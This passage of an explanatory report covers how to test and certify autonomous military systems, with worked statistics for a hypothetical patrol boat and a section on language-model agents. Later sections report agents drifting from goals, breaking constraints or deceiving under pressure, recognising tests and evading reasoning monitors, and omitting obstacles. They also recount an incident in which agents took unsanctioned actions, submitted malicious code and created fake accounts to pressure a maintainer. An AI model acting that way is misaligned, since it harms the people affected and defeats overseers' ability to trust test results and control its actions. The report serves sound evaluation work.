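An engineer can often justify only a partial belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Many prior distributions fit that belief. Conservative Bayesian inference, described in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, uses the one that gives the least support to the final claim. If the claim is that the failure rate is below 1%, that prior puts 80% of the probability at 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%. The boat then needs 173 trials without a failure for 95% confidence, instead of 299. If the engineer is 90% confident at the start,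 it needs 83.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that strong prior confidence could cut the failure-free driving needed for a self-driving car to a feasible distance. The saving is legitimate only if the prior confidence is well founded. An engineer who raises it from 80% to 90% on a hunch drops 90 trials without evidence to justify doing so.

### What breaks the arithmetic

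All these calculations assume that each run is an independent draw from the conditions the boat will face. Three hundred runs over ten nights may not be independent, because runs on the same night share the same tide, weather and crew. If all 30 runs on a night would always turn out the same way, ten nights without a failure would count as only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. The right upper limit is between that and the 1% that 300 independent runs would support.

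Decisions within a run can also affect one another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that a vehicle's successive decisions are at best approximately independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) builds an assessor's doubt about independence into the calculation. In a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input, 10,000 runs with the same input count as one trial.

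Unrepresentative scenarios can make the estimate even less reliable. Suppose the boat handles 299 call-back cases correctly in calm weather, but a fifth of real cases arise in storms. The trials support a failure rate below 1% in calm weather but include no storms, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. The autonomy guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of different conditions, so it recommends covering varied conditions instead of repeating the same ones.

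An opponent can make a representative sample misleading. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial self-driving truck software in simulation as another vehicle cut in front of the truck. The tests added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed, which supports a crash rate below about 0.15%.

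They then used two search programs to look for harmful patterns of error. After 1,000 training runs each, the first program caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs and the second in about 3%. Neither figure estimates how often the truck would crash on a road, because the first program used errors that were much less likely to occur, and braking couldn't have prevented four of the second program's nine crashes. But the first program still caused a crash every time when the researchers moved the cut-in point five metres either way. It had found a weakness that could be exploited repeatedly and that the random runs had not revealed.

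Unlike the truck, the patrol boat faces an enemy who can choose where to attack. If the enemy notices that the boat handles the channel badly and sends every attack there, the boat's expected rate of missed call-backs is 20%, not the weighted average of 3.4%. No set of weights based on past traffic can prevent this. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often the software makes mistakes around fishing boats and ferries, whose crews aren't looking for its weak points.

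Changing the software also reduces the number of trials that count toward the final version. If engineers spread 300 clean trials evenly over ten versions, the final version has only 30, which support a failure rate below 9.5%. For the same reason, the X-62A's 21 flights don't count as 21 trials of one system. Earlier trials may still count if engineers can justify assumptions about what the change did, and Salako and Muhammad cite methods for this. A system that keeps learning in service has the same problem even if nobody installs an update. The autonomy guidebook calls test results for such systems a snapshot.

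Restarting a test after each failure can let a bad boat pass. A boat with a 5% failure rate has slightly less than a 5% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. If its engineers make up to ten useless fixes and repeat the test after each one until the boat passes, its chance of passing rises to about 39%. The final report should therefore include every attempt.

An error count can also mislead if testers don't record needless and missed call-backs separately. Four errors in 1,000 decisions could be four needless call-backs in 960 cases that didn't require one, or 0.4%, but they could also be four missed call-backs in 40 cases that did, or 10%. Salako and Muhammad found that logs which don't separate the two kinds of error can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Their model assumes that assessors can tell which decisions were correct,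 which is doubtful for commander's intent. If officers would reverse their judgment in two cases out of 100, their judgments are too inconsistent to justify a claimed miss rate of 1%.

### Published guidance and stopping early

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires "robust statistical analysis" but sets no minimum number of trials. It calls for independent test data to grow until they cover the operational space "with statistical significance", with simulation helping to cover "infrequent and dangerous conditions". Test plans must also explain how changes in the system's performance relate to earlier testing. Without a set minimum, each programme has to choose a tolerable failure rate and calculate the number of trials from it. A single number wouldn't suit every weapon, because Directive 3000.09 ties the amount of testing to the possible harm.

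The simulation guidebook's rule of thumb for exploring a simulator is at least ten runs for each factor that testers vary. Twelve factors would need 120 runs, or more if the results change sharply with conditions. Those runs can show how conditions affect the boat, but they don't prove that its failure rate is low. Even if all 120 were independent, representative and free of failures, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 2.5%.

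Both guidebooks recommend sequential testing, in which testers examine the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the standard method in 1943, after a US Navy captain asked for a rule for ending anti-aircraft gunnery trials early. Testers choose an acceptable failure rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. After *f* failures and *s* successes, they calculate how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results:

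ratio = (p₁/p₀)ᶠ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ˢ

Suppose that a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable and 1% isn't, and that officials accept about a 5% risk of error in each direction. After each trial, they calculate how many times more likely the results so far would be at a 1% failure rate than at 0.1%. They reject the boat if this ratio reaches 19 and accept it if the ratio falls to 1/19. A second failure within the first 185 trials leads to rejection, while a boat with no failures passes after 326. A plan with a fixed number of trials and similar risks would need 628 trials and allow up to two failures.

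A sequential test saves the most trials when the system is bad. In an example from the simulation guidebook, a sequential test rejected a system after four failures in 11 runs, when a fixed test would have needed 50. A good boat still needs hundreds of trials, because each success is only weak evidence that failures are rare.

The method requires testers to set stopping rules in advance. If they run an ordinary fixed test, check the data every evening and stop at the first good result, they are more likely to approve a bad boat. Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, warn that checking results repeatedly can lead to incorrect conclusions unless the analysis accounts for it. They found that clinical trials use sequential methods frequently but defence testers had underused them in recent years. They saw autonomous defence systems as a promising application.

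They also identify three practical obstacles: test plans often fix the number of runs and their resources early, scoring a run can take longer than the time before the next one, and people may disagree about how a run went. All three apply to tests of commander's intent, where a panel of officers might need a week to grade a day's trials. Testers could let the panel grade batches of 50, with stopping rules designed for that schedule. An American military handbook cited by Wojton and colleagues advises planning for the longest test the rules allow, rather than the length testers expect, so that a borderline boat doesn't exhaust the budget before the trials reach a conclusion.

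## Systems built on language models and other learned agents

Software built on language models makes it especially hard to get the stable, independent trials that this arithmetic requires. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce writing. Developers turn it into an agent by adding memory, tools such as a chart or a radio, and a loop in which it plans a step, takes it and checks the result.

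A language-model agent can take the harbour order, "Ferries must be able to use the harbour tonight and tomorrow", as written, whereas with conventional software an engineer has to turn it into constraints and weights. The agent's training text also covers much that the commander left out, including that people in the water need rescuing and that a wreck can close a shallow channel. Probably no other kind of software comes as close to the unwritten knowledge that a captain brings to an order. The agent can also give a back brief in plain words, so an officer may catch a misunderstanding before the boat leaves the pier.

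The same flexibility makes these agents hard to test. An agent may respond differently to two orders that mean the same thing, or to the same order given twice. Testers also have no standard Pentagon procedure, because Manual 5000.101 leaves out generative AI.

Agents that learn by trial and error, like those built for simulated dogfights, cause fewer of these problems if engineers freeze them after training and give them no memory between missions. But such an agent usually gets its goal during training, as a score to maximise, so a commander can't change its purpose with a new sentence on the day of a mission.

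### Options for commanders and orders for swarms

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network, which it says "does not autonomously select or strike targets". According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding but does not describe the tests.

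An intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were beginning to deploy agents (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The official was enthusiastic but admitted that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

A second project is more closely related to weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes input by voice, text and touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said at the launch that people should be able to command in plain language that expresses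 "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* includes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One order is for the orchestrator to place craft 1 to 5 "in echelon left", a standard formation that testers can check on a map. Another is for the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This order is much harder to test because it doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do once one has crossed the line.

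The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work over intermittent links. The orchestrator must give operators a realistic picture of which vehicles they can reach and what the rest will do on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Testers can check this by cutting links at random and comparing the operator's screen with the vehicles' logs.

The competition has five phases, and the later ones include finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. It was supposed to take six months, but ten months after the launch the department was still promising to publish the results once the challenge ended, as Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported on 19 November. A short video from a related experiment in January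 shows a lead drone and three attack drones striking three simulated tanks within seconds. A human had chosen the targets, so the video shows coordination but not whether the swarm can follow intent.

Some of the people involved in a US drone swarm trial want to keep language models away from the weapons. OpenAI is supporting two of the competitors. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites sources who said OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not be used to operate the swarm or for targeting. The Decoder reports that several defence officials also want generative AI confined to translation, though SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the whole project.

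Confining the model to translation makes the drones' behaviour easier to test, but much of the interpretation of intent happens during translation. If the model turns "threat" into "any vessel heading east", conventional software will attack a fishing boat that is heading east. Testers should therefore save the translated instructions and have the officer who gave the order check them separately from what the drones did.

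Results for a system that advises people don't carry over to one that acts. Suppose an adviser offers three options, only one of them sound, and the commander picks that one. The adviser has done its job even if it listed the sound option last, but a weapon that ranked the options the same way and acted on its first choice would have failed. But Richard and colleagues point out that an advisory system has in effect taken over the decision if operators nearly always approve its recommendations, so they recommend recording how often operators reject its advice, and why.

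### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

The most thorough account of the testing problem is the August 2026 review by Richard and colleagues, who wrote it for a research programme at Arcadia Impact. Their 240 testing practices come from 26 documents on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and they asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, and argue that agents weaken all of them:

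| Existing tests assume that | Agents weaken this because |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into a manageable number of types | An agent can combine its tools in ways nobody listed, and similar-looking actions can have very different consequences |
| Testers know what kinds of information the system will receive | An agent chooses which sources to consult, and text it finds there can affect it like an order |
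| The connected tools and systems stay the same | An agent may gain tools or helper agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour | Each step affects the next, so a small early difference can change the whole run |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory grows, so its behaviour can change while the software version stays the same |
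| The goal stays fixed | An agent divides its goal into smaller ones and may reorder them |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass each other messages whose content nobody specified in advance |
| A person can supervise the system | An agent works fast, changes over time and is hard to understand |

One of their examples shows how the first assumption can fail. A planning agent proposes moving two army units. One is a maintenance unit moving between two support areas. The other is protecting the main attacking force and would leave an hour before the attack. A tester who classes both moves as "unit reassignments" and checks only the first would miss the one that could lose the battle.

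Memory may be the most awkward problem for the patrol boat. If its memory records that three dark craft turned out to be empty last week, it may inspect a fourth less thoroughly. Its software version hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new test. Wiping the memory before every patrol would restore the system the testers examined, but it would also erase anything useful the boat had learned about the harbour.

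Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a navy's own boats would lead each other into error. It does show that two models can pass separate tests and still be unsafe together. Testing the whole team is also difficult, because in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

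These problems are mostly reasons for doubt, not measured failures of military systems. Richard and colleagues ran no tests and inferred most of them from how agents and testing methods work. They relied on public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they found through personal contacts.

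### When initiative and error look the same

In the review, Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. The agent is showing the initiative commanders want if new intelligence justifies the change, but it is making a serious error if it has misread the commander's intent. The orders can be exactly the same in both cases, and lower units will rearrange their own work to match.

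The same thing could happen in the harbour. At 03:00 the patrol boat leaves the northern side of its box and moves close to the ferry terminal. It may have moved because it received a report of attack craft coming from the south, or because it interpreted "Protect the ferries first" as an order to stay beside them, which leaves the approach open. The track is identical in both cases, so an officer who sees only the track can't tell whether the boat should pass the test. A good outcome doesn't show that the boat interpreted the order correctly, because a misreading can put it in the right place by chance.

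A language model asked for its reasons can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with what it did. Logs are a more reliable record of what happened, such as whether the boat had opened the report before it moved, but they can't establish that the report caused the movement.

A better method is to replay the decision and change one thing. Richard and colleagues describe tools that record everything an agent received from outside, so that testers can run the same situation again. Other researchers have altered an agent's memory while keeping its surroundings constant. Testers could replay the 03:00 decision 20 times with the report and 20 times without it:

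| Runs in which the boat moves south, with the report | Runs in which it moves south, without the report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The report caused the move |
| 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Something else caused it, possibly a misreading of the order |

Testers need to run many replays because the agent may act differently each time. They could also change the report so that the attack comes from the north. If the boat still heads south, it isn't responding to the report's contents.

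Even a clear result shows only the cause. A panel of officers must still judge whether one report justified leaving the northern approach open, and its members may disagree. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers still have no accepted way to separate sensible adaptation from drift from the goal.

### Claims that remain supportable

The documented methods don't support a broad claim such as "this agent follows its commander's intent". Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims instead, and single out four kinds that testers could support once the methods mature:

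- **A bounded mission.** The agent is trustworthy in one role under stated conditions, such as screening this harbour at night with a fixed set of tools.
- **Judgment of the whole run.** Testers can recognise an unsafe step or plan even when the run ends well.
- **Enforced limits.** A separate program checks the most consequential actions against written rules and blocks any that break them.
- **Known variation.** Testers have repeated the same task often enough to know how much the agent's behaviour varies.

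The other six claims are more ambitious. Two of them are that testers can trace a change in a single system's behaviour to its cause, and that a correction reaches every part of that system in time. The remaining four apply to teams of agents, and would require testers to measure how a team differs from its members, observe the messages between members, follow errors as they spread, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group.

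Enforced limits look the most promising for a weapon, because testers can check the blocking program without predicting everything the agent might try. If the program blocks every command to use force within 500 metres of the hospital ship, it doesn't matter how the agent arrived at the command. But the program needs an accurate position for the ship, and it can't enforce the commander's purpose. In the blocked-channel case, the interception breaks none of the written limits, so the program would allow it.

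Judging whole runs takes far more work than checking results, so developers are tempted to have another language model do it. Richard and colleagues are wary of this. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with expert graders, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. A model could reasonably choose which of 10,000 simulated patrols the officers should review, but it shouldn't assign the final grade.

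Some evidence will come only from service, and Richard and colleagues would give test results an expiry date for that reason.

### Drift, broken limits and unreported obstacles

Civilian researchers have begun to measure some of these failures in agents that trade imaginary shares, write software or do office work. None of the experiments below involved a weapon or a military order.

Goal drift means an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues exposed agents to pressure towards competing goals and varied how long the agents pursued an intermediate goal before returning to the original one. All the agents drifted under pressure and drifted more after a longer intermediate phase, though the amount varied widely between models. A patrol boat would face a similar test if it spent three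 hours following a suspicious craft and then had to resume its screen.

Newer models are better at keeping to a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a stock-trading simulation where they had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Most of the recent models kept to that goal under pressure, but many carried on in the wrong direction when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

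That result matters for the swarm challenge, whose guidance states that the orchestrator may eventually have to run without access to remote computers. Aboard a small vehicle, this probably means using a smaller and weaker model. If that model misreads the order while the link is down, a stronger model may inherit its log when the link returns. Testers should try both models separately, because a good result from the largest model in a data centre isn't evidence about the one on the boat. They should then give the stronger model a log containing a mistake and see whether it checks the log against the original order.

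Commanders also change their minds, and an agent should then drop the old goal. Richard and colleagues report that, in tests that changed a user's goal during a conversation, agents with high overall success rates could still adapt slowly and recover poorly. Testers should record how long the boat takes to act on a revised order, as well as whether it eventually carries the order out.

Pressure to get results can make agents break limits. According to Richard and colleagues, many leading models violated constraints or acted deceptively under such pressure in one benchmark, and newer generations weren't reliably safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a more encouraging test, in which a model faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases, compared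 with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

The drop from 48% to zero shows how much one new version can change, and the next version could reverse it. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training, which matters because a model may have learned to pass the others.

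There is less evidence on whether agents ask when their instructions are unclear. The closest recent results concern whether a model tells the user when something blocks its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two November 2026 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

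An agent that works around a missing file without telling anyone fails in much the same way as a weapon that doesn't call its commander when it should. An unclear order is a harder test because, unlike a missing file, it doesn't produce an error message. For example, "Follow the craft that warned the ferry" seems clear until it turns out that two craft warned the ferry.

Officers could test this directly by writing each order in two versions, one that settles the decision and one that leaves it open, and counting missed and needless call-backs as before. They should also reword both versions without changing the meaning. If the boat calls back about "Keep the channel open" but not about "Don't let the channel close", it is reacting to the phrasing.

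### When the software recognises a test

A trial is useful only if the weapon would behave the same way on a real mission. Unlike ordinary software, a language model may recognize that a scenario looks artificial. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported an early public example: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators that it suspected a test.

The problem has grown since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Together, these changes make it harder for testers to use that reasoning to find out which runs the model recognised as tests.

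Suppose the patrol boat's software handles 299 call-back cases without a miss, which would normally support a miss rate below 1%. If it recognised 80% of the cases as tests and is always careful when it does, those cases are no evidence of how it would behave on a real patrol. The remaining 60 or so support only a miss rate below 5%. The news site Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. At that rate, 176 of the 299 cases would count, which would support a miss rate below about 1.7%. The number of cases that count could be lower still, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

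An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows what can go wrong when an agent gets a task it can't complete. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute was testing models' hacking ability with open internet access and some safety filters off. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute identified 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

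The testers had made mistakes too. Cyber Daily reports that they had misconfigured the tasks, leaving no apparent solution, and hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). AISI said it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. A sensible human subordinate would have reported that the task couldn't be done. In the terms used for the patrol boat, the agents missed a call-back, then harmed the interests of the people who had given them the task.

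AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. So a tester can't establish that a weapon will respect a limit by asking its software whether the limit matters, or by having it repeat the order accurately in a back brief.

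Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also included more frequent claims that they were being tested. The models may have become better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. The replays can't fully separate these explanations, and officials comparing two versions of a weapon's software could face the same difficulty.

A model can change its behaviour in response to monitoring without being sure that it is in a test. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model's behaviour. One of its examples is a model that follows instructions because a monitor might catch a violation. The navy wants autonomy for missions in which a patrol boat loses its link, and a model controlling that boat would have good reason to conclude that nobody is watching. If it behaved well on the test range only because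 it was observed, that good behaviour could disappear on these missions.

Testers can partly measure how much the software changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. They can run the same decision in an obviously artificial setting and in one built from recordings of real patrols, and vary whether the boat has any sign that someone is monitoring it. If the boat breaks more limits when the setting looks real or unobserved, the ordinary test results are too favourable. Matching results are reassuring but not conclusive, since the software may have recognised both settings as tests.

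Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test is risky, because the remaining runs may include many in which it noticed the test but didn't mention it. It would be better to make the trial harder to notice. For example, testers could disable the boat's weapon in a way the software can't detect, send the boat on eight uneventful patrols, and have a target craft appear on the ninth.

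## Deciding whether the evidence justifies use

Officials have to decide what the patrol boat may do before testers have resolved every doubt about it. They receive legal opinions and results from simulated runs, live trials and operator experiments. Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses, which a single overall score would hide. An assurance case sets out the claims officials want to rely on, the evidence for each, and the argument connecting them. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook lists assurance cases among its best practices.

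### An assurance case for the patrol boat

Suppose the maker claims that "the patrol boat follows its commander's intent without calling back." Reviewers can reject this quickly, because the boat's failures in the blocked channel contradict it. Adding "almost always" wouldn't be enough to fix the claim, because it still wouldn't specify the commander, harbour, enemy or software version.

Narrower claims are easier to check. The following invented case covers one software version, in one harbour, from 22:00 to 06:00:

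| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat stays in its box and returns when a stop condition occurs | 60 live patrols, each with a stop condition, and no breaches | Supports only a failure rate below 5%, and no patrol met a storm | Allow, in waves no higher than those tested |
| It can safely follow and warn any craft without asking | 200 live encounters with volunteer skippers and no dangerous approach | Supports a rate below 1.5%, but the volunteers knew it was a trial | Allow, with an enforced minimum distance |
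| It can intercept attack craft outside the channel if an officer approves each time | 30 live runs without an error, and officers refused 45 of 50 unsound requests | Officers approved the other five, and each supervised only one boat | Allow, with one officer per boat |
| It can intercept outside the channel alone when the link is dead | In simulation, it missed 2 of 100 call-backs with a person in the water and 5 of 100 with two ferries under attack | The true rates could be about 6% and 10%, and there are only 30 live runs | Not yet |
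| It can intercept in the channel | It missed 20 of 100 call-backs | The evidence contradicts the claim | Forbid |

The third and fourth claims concern the same action but need very different evidence, because only the fourth depends on the boat recognising when its orders no longer cover the situation. Under the third, the boat must request an officer's approval for every interception, and a separate program can block any interception that lacks it.

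All five claims also assume that the boat's estimate of its position is correct. If false navigation signals shifted that estimate by 600 metres, the boat could intercept in the channel while its log showed open water. The case should state this assumption once and support it with separate evidence, such as trials in which testers feed the boat false positions.

People who write an assurance case naturally look for evidence that supports it, so the navy can have a second team list what would make each claim false and find out whether anyone checked for it. For the second claim, the team might ask what happens if the boat follows a trawler and runs into its nets. Whoever accepts a gap in the evidence should sign for it, so the commander who sends the boat out can tell accepted risks from overlooked ones.

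### Staged authority

The navy doesn't have to wait for the fourth claim before it uses the boat. It can grant permissions in stages:

1. A human crew steers while the software records what it would have done.
2. The boat patrols, follows and warns by itself.
3. It intercepts outside the channel when an officer approves.
4. It intercepts outside the channel by itself when the link is dead.

This is task-based certification done in steps, and the evidence required for each step is set before the previous step begins. Approval sets the maximum the boat may do, and a commander can always allow less on a given night.

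The third stage can supply evidence for the fourth. Before each request, the boat records whether it would have gone ahead if it had been free to choose. Suppose officers refuse 40 requests in a year and the boat would have gone ahead in three of them. That is 7.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 18%. Even if the boat would have held back every time, the navy would need 59 refusals to support a rate below 5%. If officers refuse one request in ten and the boat makes two a week, collecting 59 would take nearly six years. Service alone would supply evidence too slowly, so the navy would still need built cases on a range. It should also have a panel regrade some of the approved requests, because a tired officer may have approved a few that deserved refusal.

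Oktenli's rule that a weapon should lose permissions at once and regain them slowly makes sense over months as well as within a single patrol. After one unexplained interception, the boat should drop to the second stage that night, and the navy can investigate afterwards.

Certifying tasks separately leaves the transitions between them untested. The boat may be certified to follow a craft anywhere and to intercept outside the channel, but a pursuit can cross the channel's edge within seconds. Testers need runs that move from one task to another, including some in which an officer's approval arrives just after the target has entered the channel.

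### Limits enforced while the boat runs

Engineers can put the channel ban in a separate checking program like the one Richard and colleagues suggest. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls this approach runtime assurance. Testers can send forbidden commands straight to the checking program without waiting for the main software to make a mistake. If it blocks all of 3,000 varied commands, they can support the claim that its failure rate is below 0.1%. Showing this with live interceptions would be far too expensive.

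Testers should also check what happens after the program blocks a command. If it stops the engine, the boat may drift in the channel it was protecting. Testers should record every block. If the boat stayed within its limits only because the program blocked 40 commands in one night, the system issuing those commands is making poor decisions, and its next mistake may be one that no written limit covers.

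### Monitoring and expiry

In service, the navy can watch for changes by comparing counts of events such as blocked commands with the counts from trials. If the program blocked an average of about one command every ten patrols during trials, and that rate had not changed, five or more blocks in the next ten patrols would happen only about 0.4% of the time. That many blocks would justify suspending interception until engineers find the cause. Officers should also review a random sample of uneventful patrols, because a missed call-back that happened to end well would not raise an alarm.

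Approval should lapse on a fixed date, as Richard and colleagues propose for test results, and earlier if something important changes:

| Change | Why the old results may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced decision software | Mistakes may appear in situations it used to handle | All call-back cases, plus new ones its developers haven't seen |
| New tools, memory or instructions for a language model | Behaviour can change under the same version number | The same, with orders reworded |
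| New camera, radar or sensor software | The boat may detect people later or less often | Detection trials, then cases close to the 200-metre limit |
| New harbour or season | Traffic, depth and weather differ | New built cases and live patrols there |
| New kind of attack craft | The boat's confidence may no longer mean what it did | Recognition trials, with interception by approval only until then |
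| New task, such as escorting a convoy | The purpose and priorities differ | A new order, a new panel and a new assurance case |
| More boats per officer | Each request gets less attention | The operator trial |

Some of these changes would also require another senior review under Directive 3000.09, but testers should check smaller changes too. Developers often describe an update as minor, and testers can check that by replaying 1,000 recorded decisions through the old and new versions. If 12 decisions differ, officers can examine those 12 the same day. Even if none differ, the update may have changed how the boat handles situations that weren't recorded, so it's worth running a smaller set of new cases too.

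The unit that needs the boat tonight shouldn't be able to extend an expired approval by itself. The checking program can enforce this by keeping interception disabled unless the date, harbour and software version all match the approval.

### Who should run the tests

The weight a result deserves depends on who produced it. A report of no missed call-backs in 300 cases means little if the people who trained the boat also chose the cases.

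| Who tests | Independence | Access | Realism | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Complete | Mostly simulation and its own range | Whatever it chooses to release |
| A buyer running a demonstration or prize contest | Some, but the buyer may want a success to announce | Usually limited to behaviour | A few short, scripted tasks | Winners and videos |
| A service test agency | Separate from the programme office, but part of the service that wants the boat | Good, if the contract provides for it | Typical crews in realistic conditions | Usually little |
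| The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Outside the services, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress | Test plans and data, including classified data | Depends on the tests it oversees | Until mid-2026, annual reports |
| Outside reviewers, such as auditors or academics | Greatest | Whatever others give them | They seldom run trials | Often a full report |

Developers are best placed to find missed call-backs, because they can run millions of cases and inspect the software's internal records. They can credibly report that a failure exists, but their claim that failures are rare needs support from test cases that someone else supplies and grades.

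A contest can show that a system can ask for help in a situation the buyer chose, and it lets the buyer compare competitors under identical conditions. But a few runs per system can't establish that it rarely fails to call back when it should. Contestants also have a reason to suppress requests for help if judges see them as a sign of weakness. A buyer can correct this by including tasks in which going ahead without asking loses points.

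A service test agency could come closest to measuring the rate itself. It can withhold test cases from the developer, use ordinary sailors as operators, cut the link without warning, and repeat the trial after an update. Its weakness is that its officers may later work for admirals who promised the boat by a certain date.

DOT&E mostly oversees tests that others carry out. It could establish whether a trial included enough situations that needed a call-back, whether anyone changed the scoring afterwards, and whether the boat tested was the one the navy will deploy. The last check matters because DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists differences between tested and fielded systems among the reasons it judged some tests inadequate or only partly adequate.

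Outside reviewers who have the logs can regrade a sample of recorded decisions blind and recalculate the error rates. Without the logs, they can assess only the method. If the navy gives them the logs but prevents them from publishing the number of trials, readers still can't tell whether the error rates are based on 30 trials or 3,000.

### The Director's office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to an August letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. He cited a review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected the cuts to save $300 million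 a year.

The order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The group that covers naval weapons, which would oversee the patrol boat, went from 15 posts to 6 and then to 8. Over the same period, the number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 to 173. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly four.

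Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified work harder to oversee. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It described a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that the findings include no confirmed case.

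DOT&E still approved 87 test plans and published 28 evaluations of individual systems in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended four months after the order. It judged 16 of 26 tests adequate, a share similar to earlier years, though most of that testing would have been planned before the cuts. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, only 4 (36%) were fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five even if the underlying rate had not changed.

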